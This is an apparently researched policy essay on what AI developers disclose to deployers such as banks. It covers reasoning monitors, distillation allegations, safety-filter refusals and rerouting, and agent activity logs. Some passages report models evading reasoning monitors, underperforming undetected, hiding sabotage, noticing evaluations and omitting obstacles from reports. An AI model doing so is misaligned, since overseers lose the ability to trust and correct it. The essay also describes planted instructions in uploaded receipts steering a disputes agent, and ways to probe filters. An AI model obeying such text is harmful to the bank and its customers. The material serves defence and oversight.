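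An auditor would want to know what the agent took into account. If the reasoning behind a rejected claim mentioned the customer's nationality, the bank would have good reason to investigate, even if the final letter cited only the deadline.

Reasoning could also expose an attack while it is happening. A merchant contesting a refund might upload a receipt with a line of white text instructing AI systems to close the case in the merchant's favour. If the agent obeys, the bank's activity log shows that it read a receipt and closed a case, both of which it is allowed to do. The agent's reasoning may reveal that it was following an instruction in the receipt. Software that read the reasoning before the bank's code carried out the agent's request could prevent the closure. Monitors that can read a model's reasoning have generally caught more misbehaviour than monitors that see only its actions,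 and OpenAI describes the advantage as large.

Tests before release are no substitute for this, because a model may behave differently in use. Rao and colleagues point out that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found the GPT-6.2 models more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. A bank that sees only the agent's report might therefore believe that the agent had checked every document when two files had failed to open.

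### How far to trust what a model writes

In 2024 OpenAI made its hopes for monitoring conditional on the reasoning being "faithful and legible". Legible reasoning can still be unfaithful, meaning that the written steps do not match the calculation that produced the answer. For example, a model might favour a merchant because the merchant's letter came last in the prompt, but then write three sensible sentences about the refund policy.

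OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a model can also keep things out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra's monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning) fell compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card calls the decrease "substantial" and that OpenAI's chief scientist is "deeply worried" by the trend.

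OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. It saw no evidence that Astra concealed messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, it found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

Although nobody at the bank has told its disputes agent to hide anything, a merchant who plants an instruction in a receipt can also tell the agent not to mention it in its reasoning. That is fairly close to what OpenAI tested, and it is the case in which the bank most needs the reasoning. However, OpenAI found Astra much more resistant to planted instructions than GPT-5.6 Sol, so fewer of these attacks should succeed.

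The trend seems to have continued. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi expects such monitoring to soon have little value "where it matters", but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

Changes in how developers build models could make the models' reasoning harder to follow. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly so that it can do more computation without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's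 chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

To estimate roughly how lower monitorability would affect the bank, suppose an attacker has misled the agent in 1% of cases and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| Share of bad cases the monitor catches | Chance that a flagged case is bad | Chance that an unflagged case is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29% | 0.2% |
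| 40% | 17% | 0.6% |

The weaker monitor's flags are still worth checking, because a flagged case is far more likely than average to be bad. But a case it leaves unflagged is three times as likely to be bad as one the better monitor leaves unflagged. Reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for clearing a decision, and an auditor should not accept a clean trace as proof that the agent acted properly.

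### Why rivals want it

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do this with their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same without permission by sending a stronger model many prompts and training its own model to imitate the replies.

Reasoning is better training material than answers alone. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude has to find the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The answer is 21, and a model trained on it learns a single fact. The summary of Claude's reasoning also gives the steps:

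1,071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A model trained on thousands of examples like this can learn the method and apply it to other numbers. On harder problems, the raw text may also contain false starts and the model's recovery from them, which a polished answer leaves out. A summary does not always protect the developer, since the one in this example reveals the whole method.

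### The allegations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to copy it (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers. It says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

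| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Two of the alleged campaigns directly targeted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

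OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House of Representatives committee on China. According to Just Security, the company said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

The public evidence for this is thin. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners that had seen the same activity. It does not name the partners, and it published no records that an outsider could check. Its post includes no response from the three companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both attribute the claims to Anthropic, so neither report independently confirms them.

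Anthropic also asserts that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, but counting exchanges cannot establish how much a model improved. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it supports export controls on advanced chips and presents the campaigns as an argument for them. The number of exchanges is more credible, because Anthropic can count requests on its own servers.

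### Would identified customers add to the risk?

If Anthropic is right, hiding the raw reasoning did not prevent large-scale copying. By October 2025 its newer models were returning summaries of their reasoning, and the alleged copiers found ordinary answers useful enough to send millions of prompts. However, the attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning suggest that the hidden text would have given them something the answers did not. A developer that published its models' raw reasoning would probably make copying easier.

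Anthropic's terms already forbade the alleged copying, but a contract does little to deter a customer using a false name. It is a much stronger deterrent to a bank, which has a known address, assets that a court can seize and regulators who would ask about the breach. A contract for sharing hidden reasoning with a bank could forbid the bank to train models on the reasoning, limit which staff and suppliers see it, and require the bank to delete it after a set period.

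The main remaining risk is a leak of a bank's records. An agent that handles 1,000 disputes a day produces 365,000 traces a year, more than twice the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. But nearly all of the bank's traces would be about card refunds, and the alleged copiers mostly wanted coding, tool use and general reasoning. If the bank's programmers used the same model to write software, their traces would be much more valuable to a copier. A developer could therefore release reasoning for the disputes agent and withhold it for coding.

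Vetting has weaknesses too. Anthropic reports that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. As with token probabilities, strict vetting would keep out some small, honest deployers.

Developers have already made exceptions for selected customers. Anthropic's October 2025 documentation invited customers who, "in rare cases", needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team. In January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking* told its cloud customers to ask their account team. Anthropic apparently thought the risk was acceptable for some customers when it wrote the offer. Its current documentation says that no display setting returns the raw text, but this does not rule out a private agreement.

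Without such an agreement, a bank that asks for an explanation can trigger the defences against copying. Anthropic warns that several current models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and that the refusal will carry the label "reasoning_extraction". One of the suspicious prompts that Anthropic paraphrases asks for conclusions backed by "complete and transparent reasoning", which a bank's compliance department might well write into its own instructions. Anthropic says it looks for the pattern across many coordinated accounts, so one bank's repeated prompt should look different, but the bank cannot see how the system classifies it.

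### Disclosure after an incident

A developer could also keep the reasoning hidden unless something goes wrong. The encrypted copies make this fairly easy. The bank stores them with its other records, and after an incident it sends the relevant ones to the developer, which decrypts them and shows the text to the bank's investigators. This could work even if the developer had kept no copy of the conversation. A bank that asked about 20 incidents a month would receive 240 traces a year, far fewer than the 150,000 exchanges in the smallest campaign that Anthropic alleges.

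The restrictions on reusing encrypted reasoning would even help here. Anthropic's servers use a signature to verify that Claude produced a block, and on the newest models they also check that the conversation before it has not changed. This would let an investigator be more confident that the bank had supplied the right block and had not altered the preceding conversation. The developer would have to keep its old decryption keys for as long as customers might need them. It would also need to commit in advance to disclosing the reasoning, because it has a reason to refuse when the reasoning suggests that its model was at fault.

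Disclosure after the event cannot stop the agent from following an instruction in the merchant's receipt. To prevent that, the developer could run the bank's check on its own servers. The bank would supply a question, such as "Did the agent follow an instruction it found in a document?", and the developer's monitor would read the reasoning and answer yes or no before the bank carried out the action. A rival would learn very little from these answers. OpenAI says it already monitors all external use of Astra with tools for signs of misalignment, so it already pays for much of the computing. The bank would have to trust a monitor it could not inspect, but it could test the monitor by planting its own instructions and counting how many it caught.

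## Notices when a safety filter blocks, flags or reroutes a request

The developer already runs safety classifiers for its own purposes, and the bank's check on hidden reasoning would add to them. When one of these classifiers fires, the developer may refuse the request, cut an answer off halfway, hand the work to a weaker model, hold the request for another check or suspend the account. Several of these look like ordinary faults to the bank, because its software gets an empty, slow or oddly poor answer. But the bank should react differently to each cause. It can resend a request after a fault and reword a prompt after a false alarm, but it should call its security team if a customer is attacking the agent.

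### What the companies report

Microsoft gives its customers the most detail. Its *Content filter annotations* describes ratings in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each rating has a severity level (safe, low, medium or high) and a true-or-false field for whether the filter blocked the text. Microsoft's customers can receive ratings even at levels where they have switched blocking off. Suppose one of the bank's customers tells its agent that a man hit her and took her card. With blocking off, the agent could keep helping her, and the violence rating could prompt the bank's software to alert staff.

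Microsoft also offers optional detectors for attacks typed by the user and for prompt injection, which it calls indirect attacks. A customer can set them to report an attack without blocking it. If a merchant hid an instruction in a receipt, the detector would alert the bank even if the instruction never appeared in the model's reasoning.

OpenAI reports much less about suspected hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose traffic looks suspicious too often may temporarily lose access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and its requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If the organisation attaches a separate safety identifier for each user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation. The page mentions a seven-day period, so a bank could lose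 its agent for a week because one of its customers pasted in malicious code. The bank can reduce this risk by sending the identifiers, which give OpenAI more information about who is making each request.

Customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI does not store, can also have individual requests blocked, sometimes partway through an answer.

| Service | What the deployer receives | When |
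|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Category, severity and whether the filter blocked the text | With annotations on, whether or not it blocks |
| Anthropic's Claude API | A refusal marker, usually with a category and an explanation | When a classifier declines a request |
| OpenAI's API, for models with strong hacking abilities | An error code | When OpenAI blocks a request or suspends access |

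A check can also delay an answer without blocking it. OpenAI warns that API requests may take longer while an additional check runs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. For example, a bank's agent could stop after freezing a customer's card but before telling her. The bank would then need to know whether its software should wait, start again or pass the case to a person.

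### A refusal, field by field

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* includes a sample of what a deployer gets when Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, declines a request.

| Field | Value in the sample | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| id | A unique code | It can find this response in its log |
| model | claude-fable-5 | This model was the one that declined |
| content | Empty | There is no answer to show the customer |
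| stop_reason | refusal | A classifier declined the request, so this is not a fault |
| category | cyber | The request fell under the policy on hacking |
| explanation | One sentence about possible cyber harm | Staff can read it, but software should not rely on the wording |
| input_tokens | 412 | This was the length of the request |
| output_tokens | 0 | The refusal came before the model wrote anything |

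The remaining fields only label the response as a refusal and as a message from the assistant. The response arrives with HTTP status code 200, which means success, so a monitoring tool that counts only errors would miss the refusal.

Anthropic uses five categories: hacking, biology, developing competing AI models, trying to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The category can also be blank, which Anthropic describes as a normal and permanent value. It warns that harmless work can set off the filters for hacking, biology, AI development and other harms.

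The response does not identify which passage caused the refusal. The bank's request might contain its standing instructions, a page of fraud policy and a scam message the customer received, and any of these could have triggered it. The bank could find out by resending the request with parts removed, but the developer might mistake this for an attempt to probe the filter.

Even so, the category lets a bank measure false alarms. If staff read 40 refusals marked "cyber" and find that 38 of the requests came from fraud victims quoting messages they had received, the bank has good evidence to take to Anthropic. In the meantime, it could send such cases straight to staff.

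### Handing the request to a weaker model

Rerouting is harder to notice than a refusal because the customer still gets an answer. OpenAI rerouted some requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. The request logs included the name of the model that had answered. OpenAI added an on-screen notice first to a test version of the command-line tool and promised to add it to the other versions within days.

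Some users discovered for themselves that their requests had been rerouted. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user reports that Codex suddenly became slower and felt very different one afternoon. The user switched on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had completed the response. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes a statement that the company planned to add notifications to all its Codex products. OpenAI was therefore recording the switch for each response before it had told every user where to find that record. These posts don't show how many people were affected.

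OpenAI also said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. With account-level checks, a programmer with a flagged account may get the weaker model for everything, including work unrelated to the flag. Users could regain access by verifying their identity.

That pairing no longer applies to many users. According to *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, subscribers cannot choose either model in Codex now. OpenAI's current API page describes errors and suspensions instead of a fallback model. Like the Claude Code alias, OpenAI's cyber aliases can also point to different models for different customers, depending on their approved access.

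Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that the company's apps automatically switch a flagged request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks the request unless the deployer has asked for a fallback. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and customers cannot turn it off, but the system records an event each time a request is switched.

The same arrangement now covers newer models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted fallbacks for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A bank can name a fallback it has already tested, or let Anthropic choose one for each category of refusal. The API's list of models does not include Anthropic's choices for each model, so a bank that lets Anthropic choose has to read them from the responses.

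When a request falls back to another model, the response includes the name of the model that answered and a block recording which model declined, which took over and the category of the refusal. A bank that counted only these blocks would undercount the fallbacks. After one refusal, Anthropic may send later messages in the conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour, and those responses have no such block because no model declined the messages. If Fable declines the third of ten messages and Opus answers it and the rest, eight answers come from Opus but only one contains the block. To count every fallback, the bank would have to check the model name and the usage record on every response.

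Agents need further care when a model is interrupted midway through a streamed answer, because the fallback model receives the text written so far but not any tool requests. If the bank's software had already acted on a request to freeze a card, the fallback model would have no record of the freeze unless the bank supplied one.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This average may not apply to a bank's fraud desk, where customers constantly paste in scam messages. Interconnects found the hacking and biology filters "quite sensitive".

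### A safeguard designed to be invisible

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also limited the model's help with building competing AI systems, and it did not intend to tell users when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since removed from the system card. Anthropic would make Fable less effective on these requests by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal numbers or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Because the requests would not go to another model, a deployer could not have detected the limit by checking the model name on each response.

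Anthropic estimated that weakened answers would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of the total and sent average traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI companies probably send far more than average, which would lower the percentage, but an affected company could still have received weakened answers often enough to spoil its research.

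Anthropic's policy of hiding capability limits on Claude Fable 5 lasted about a day. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports objections from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden limits "appalling". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. In its apps, Anthropic now openly reroutes flagged requests to an Opus model, and API customers get a refusal with its own category.

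### How a fallback distorts a test

Suppose a bank tests a strong model that handles 92% of cases correctly when it answers them itself. The developer sends flagged cases to a weaker model, which handles 80% correctly. If 40% of the test cases contain scam messages that trigger the filter, the score is

0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 80% = 87.2%

The bank would record this as the strong model's score, although that model answered only 60% of the cases. The same two models would produce different scores at other rates of rerouting:

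| Share of cases rerouted | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% |
| 1% | 91.9% |
| 10% | 90.8% |
| 40% | 87.2% |

The mixed score is still a fair guide to the service the fraud desk would get, provided its real cases resemble the test, but a poor one for a department whose requests rarely trigger the filter. If a rival model scored 89% on both kinds of work, the bank should choose the rival for the fraud desk and the first model for the other department. Without a record of the rerouting, the bank would probably choose the rival for both.

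The score can also change even if neither model changes. If the developer made its filter less sensitive and rerouting fell from 40% to 10%, the score would rise by 3.6 points. A bank that had edited its prompt that week might wrongly attribute the rise to the edit.

Anthropic's system card contains a real mixed score. Fable 5 and a restricted model, Mythos 5, have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable fell back to Opus in 20.9% of its trials, so a simple mix would predict

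0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%

Fable actually scored 84.3%. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, Opus may have done worse when taking over work that another model had started, or some of the gap may be due to chance. A deployer therefore needs to know which requests fell back, because the percentage alone isn't enough to reliably correct its own test.

Testers can account for rerouted requests if the developer reports each one. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, lets them name up to three fallback models for a test and records a refusal if every model declines. A bank could run its test without a fallback to see how the stronger model performs alone, then with one to see what its customers would get.

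### Warnings that only the developer can give

A filter notice covers only the deployer's own traffic, whereas the developer can also see attacks on its other customers. If 30 retailers each receive one invoice containing the same planted instruction, only the developer is in a position to see the pattern.

Developers publish some of what they learn in threat reports, which describe attacks after they happen. Anthropic's February account of the alleged copying campaigns is one example. A security team could use such a report to learn what to look for, but could not load it into software that checks incoming documents.

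Account notices reach the right customer but can be very brief. In one of its older notices, OpenAI tells users only that their conversations have "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". OpenAI adds that an automated notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation. A bank should therefore not close a customer's account because of such a notice.

A machine-readable indicator would be more useful. It could contain a fingerprint of the planted text, the kind of document that carried it, the date the developer first saw it and an expiry date. The bank's software could search old files for the same text, hold new documents that contained it and add a harmless imitation to the bank's tests. An exact fingerprint would miss a version with one word changed, while a broader pattern would produce false alarms. If 5 of 100,000 documents contained the attack, and the broader pattern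 caught all five but wrongly matched 0.1% of the rest, staff would have about 105 documents to check. Staff could manage that many, but the bank should not reject all 105 automatically.

Developers have begun to exchange warnings. In the programme for a workshop on AI incidents, NIST credits the Frontier Model Forum with a "first-of-its-kind" mechanism for sharing information about threats from frontier AI. A bank would benefit only if one of the Forum's members passed the warning on. The programme also summarises a talk by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, who separates information-sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Sending an indicator of an attack to banks the attacker has not yet reached is information-sharing, while telling a victim what happened is incident reporting.

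On 10 September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access had occurred 84 days earlier, on 18 June, and OpenAI had learned of it in August. The government was an affected third party, not a deployer, so this delay does not show how quickly OpenAI warns its own customers.

OpenAI did not know about the access for the first 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better detection could therefore have saved more time than a faster notice. An organisation that deleted its access logs after 60 days would have lost the records it needed to investigate.

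### Feedback and people who probe the filter

Developers worry that detailed feedback would help people find a filter's weak points, the same concern that prompted NIST's question about harmful disclosures. Anthropic made this argument for its hidden safeguard in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, which takes time, while an invisible one could be narrower, have very few false alarms and be released sooner.

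This is a real drawback, and it affects honest customers too. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. But secrecy had also harmed these customers, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

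The risk depends on what the developer discloses. A severity score, like a published threshold, could help someone reword a request to get past the filter. A category such as "cyber" reveals much less, particularly to someone who already knows the request was about hacking. The name of the model that answered reveals that a filter acted, but not how close the request was to its threshold. Disclosing the name also protects the deployer's tests, so the security case for withholding it is weak. Even without being told, the Codex user suspected a switch from the speed and feel of the answers.

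Anthropic also makes probing more expensive by charging for refusals that come before any output in three categories: biology, competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it measures few false alarms in these categories. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the hacking category, which a fraud victim's pasted message would be most likely to trigger.

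Delaying the details would slow probing. The developer could report a refusal immediately and provide the severity score a week later. The bank would still know at once to pass the customer to a person, and it could use the later scores to study false alarms. But a delayed score would not help stop an attack in progress, and a delayed notice of rerouting would leave staff relying on the weaker model's answers until it arrived.

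A bank could also show its customers only a message that a member of staff will take over, while its security administrators see the category, the severity and any attack warning. This works less well when the deployer is one person with an API account, because that person may also be the one probing the filter. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an access programme for people whose security work might set off its monitors. A developer could use similar vetting to decide who receives severity scores, and still give every deployer the refusal category and the name of the model that answered.

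## Activity logs for workplace AI agents

An activity log records the whole sequence of model calls and tool calls an agent makes to finish a task. There may be dozens of these, whereas a filter notice covers only one request. OpenAI and Anthropic supply activity logs to organisations whose employees use their assistants and agents, and these logs are probably the most developed telemetry either company offers. A bank can get them for the agents its staff use, but it has to keep most of the records itself for a customer-service agent it built on an API.

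The bank gets the logs in two ways. It uses a compliance interface to collect records that the developer made on its own servers. The agent's software also uses a telemetry export to send records to a server that the bank runs.

### The compliance interfaces

OpenAI supplies its logs as files that each cover a fixed period and do not change. According to a December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), the files are available within minutes. For the coding agent Codex, the logs record the prompt, response, user, time, model and number of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Governance*. Elastic, which sells log-search software, describes a separate log for the agents that customers set up inside ChatGPT. It covers the agents' runs, messages, use of stored memory, and calls to connectors, which link an agent to outside services such as email.

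Anthropic's Activity Feed records who did what and when, such as an employee starting a chat, but it contains no prompts or answers, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. Those are in session transcripts, which the bank can read only with a key that has a separate permission. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes a transcript as the sequence of prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results in one conversation.

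Anthropic's Compliance API did not cover its desktop agents until August 2026. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, published on 11 August, says the change "closes a gap". Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. By November the API also covered Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, and the Claude add-ins for Microsoft's and Google's office software. In July, OpenAI's compliance logs still did not cover Atlas, its browser, which includes an agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told customers that need such logs to treat Atlas as "out of scope for now".

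| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | In the logs | In session transcripts only |
| Delay | Minutes | Up to a minute for events, usually minutes for transcripts |
| Coding agent | Codex included | Claude Code included, with exceptions |
| Browser agent | Atlas not included in July 2026 | Claude in Chrome included |
| Prompts from software built on the API | Not included | Not included |

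The last row means a bank's own disputes agent would not appear in either company's records. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, confirms this for OpenAI and advises customers to put a check inside their own software instead.

Coverage can also depend on how an employee logs in. Anthropic's transcripts omit Claude Code sessions that use an API key, run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or run in Claude Code's own cloud service. OpenAI avoids such gaps among its own staff by forcing them to log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, and a bank could do the same.

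Anthropic keeps event records for six years. It keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' machines for the same time unless the customer sets another period. Cowork sessions in the cloud have no default retention period, and once someone deletes one, the bank can no longer retrieve it. Sessions under zero data retention leave no transcript. OpenAI says it keeps its API audit logs, which record administrative events, on a best-effort basis and only for customers that have switched them on.

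### Traces, spans and attributes

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, so that tools from different companies can read the same data. A trace is the record of one task and consists of spans. Each span is a single step with a start and an end, and it usually has a parent, the larger step it belongs to. Attributes are labelled facts attached to a span, such as the name of a tool.

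The standard's conventions for generative AI give common names to model-related attributes. For example, "gen_ai.request.model" is the model the software requested, "gen_ai.response.model" is the one that answered, and "gen_ai.tool.name" is the tool the agent used. A bank that compared the first two could notice some of the requests that safety filters rerouted to another model. Under the conventions, software should leave out prompts and answers unless the customer switches them on. In 2025 the conventions were still officially in development, so the names could change.

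Claude Code mostly uses its own names, such as "claude_code.llm_request" for a call to the model. A bank that used agents from several developers would have to translate the names before searching all its traces together.

All three of the companies' main work agents leave out content by default, with some exceptions:

- Claude Code can export traces, but the feature is in beta and off by default. According to Anthropic, the spans hide prompts and the details of tool calls until the customer changes further settings.
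- Cowork exports events instead of spans. They contain only metadata (facts about a step, without the text) on current versions, but Anthropic warns that some older versions send content unless an administrator forbids it.
- Codex exports model requests and decisions about tools. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*, a practitioner's blog post, advises leaving prompts out unless the security team has approved them, because employees may have pasted in passwords.

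The bank receives these records as the agent works and decides how long to keep them. Anthropic offers Cowork's export on its Team and Enterprise plans but transcripts only on Enterprise, so a small bank may have only the export.

### A statement sent to the wrong customer

Suppose two of a bank's customers are called Ana Costa. One of them emails to ask for her card statement, and an employee tells a desktop agent to send it. The agent reads the email, searches the customer database by name, finds two records and picks the wrong one. The employee approves the message, and one customer receives the other's statement. A simplified trace might look like this:

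| Span | Starts at | Lasts | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 0 s | 23 s | Employee, session, prompt number |
| Model call | 0 s | 3 s | Model, tokens |
| Read email | 3 s | 1 s | Message number, success |
| Model call | 4 s | 4 s | Model, tokens |
| Query database | 8 s | 2 s | Search for "Ana Costa", two records, success |
| Model call | 10 s | 6 s | Model, tokens |
| Wait for approval | 16 s | 2 s | Employee approved |
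| Send file | 18 s | 2 s | File name, recipient, success |
| Model call | 20 s | 3 s | Model, tokens |

Every step succeeded, and the agent had permission for all of them. Anthropic (2026) gives a similar example in its reply to NIST's consultation. A user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either.

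To reconstruct the mistake, the security team first needs the prompt number to find this task's events in a day's logs. Cowork attaches such a number to every event that a prompt triggers. The order of the spans shows that the agent searched the database after reading the email, and the search text and the two records show the cause. The two-second wait before approval suggests that the employee didn't check the account number. With metadata alone, the team would know that the agent had queried a database and sent a file, but not which customers were involved.

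If the agent had delegated the search to a helper, Claude Code would have nested the helper's spans under the main agent's call to it, so the bank could tell which of them made the mistake.

To prevent a repeat, the team needs the name of the tool and the arguments the agent gave it. The team could then make the database tool reject searches by name alone, or make the mail tool check that the account number on a statement belongs to the recipient. The bank has to build such a rule into its tools because the whole task took 23 seconds and a transcript may take minutes to appear. Anthropic's *Compliance API* also describes inference hooks, which let the bank's security server check each prompt first and block it. But the employee's prompt was harmless, so a check on prompts alone would probably have let it through.

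Cowork also has an automatic approval mode, in which a classifier decides whether each tool call may go ahead. The exported event records whether the classifier allowed the call, blocked it or gave no usable verdict. If the employee had been using this mode, the log would show that a classifier had approved the message, and the bank could count how often the classifier let mistakes through.

A regression test checks that an old fault has not returned. The bank would replace the database with a fake one that always returns the same two records, replace the mail tool with one that sends nothing, and run the task again. To do this, the bank needs the original prompt, the text of the email, the database's reply and the name of the model that answered each turn. Anthropic's transcripts contain all of these.

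However, the transcripts leave out the standing instructions, tool definitions and connector settings, so the bank must keep its own dated copies to be able to recreate the conditions. Placeholders replace PDFs and images, so the statement itself would be missing if it was a PDF. Tool results are cut off after 10,000 bytes unless the bank asks for more, up to about a megabyte. If the first Ana Costa had a long record, the second might not appear in the transcript, and the agent's mistake would be impossible to understand.

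One run of the test isn't enough, because the model may choose differently each time. Suppose the agent picks the wrong customer in 6 of 20 runs before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards. If the failure rate were still 30%, the chance of 20 clean runs would be

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

so the repair almost certainly helped. If the agent had originally failed only 5% of the time, 20 clean runs would happen by luck in 36% of cases (0.95²⁰), and the bank would need many more runs.

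### When the agent runs on the developer's servers

When an agent runs on an employee's laptop, the bank can check the developer's log against its own records. Its security software can log which files a program opened, and its network equipment can log where data went. Anthropic says its transcripts of local sessions cover only what reaches its servers, so a file that Claude never read will not appear in them.

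If the session runs in Anthropic's cloud, the bank has no laptop to inspect. It still sees any request that reaches its own database or mail server, but it depends on Anthropic's record for everything that happens inside the session.

Even transcripts of local sessions omit some of what the agent reads on the developer's side. When Claude searches the web or runs code with Anthropic's own tools, the transcript keeps the search query or the code but replaces the results with a count of the omitted items. If a planted instruction on a web page misled the agent, the bank would know what the agent had searched for and what it did next, but would not see the instruction. The transcripts also omit the model's reasoning.

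A log of tool calls can omit much of what happens within a single step. If an agent runs a script that copies 50 customer files, the trace may contain one span for the script and nothing about the files. Claude Code passes an identifier to the scripts it starts, and a script written to use that identifier can add its own spans to the trace. A script the agent has just written is unlikely to do this unless somebody told the agent to build it in.

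The log may not name a person. In Claude Tag, an agent that employees can summon in the chat service Slack, each session belongs to the agent, and the field for the employee who started it can be empty. Scheduled Cowork tasks also belong to an agent, and the session record omits the task's name.

Claude Code can link the bank's records to the developer's. When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, it sends a trace identifier with each model request and stores the reference that comes back. Anthropic says this connects the customer's spans to the trace on its servers. This is the closest thing to a joint record of a request in either company's agent logs. The reference could help Anthropic's engineers find the right request after a complaint, but it could not serve as a server label because each trace has a different identifier.

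### Checking that a log is complete

A bank cannot prove from Anthropic's records that it has all of them. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* says that the lists of events come without a total count or a checksum (a short code computed from the data, which changes if anything is missing). The bank can document that it collected every page it received, but this does not show that those pages included every event. Recording starts when the bank first switches on the interface, and Anthropic does not add earlier activity.

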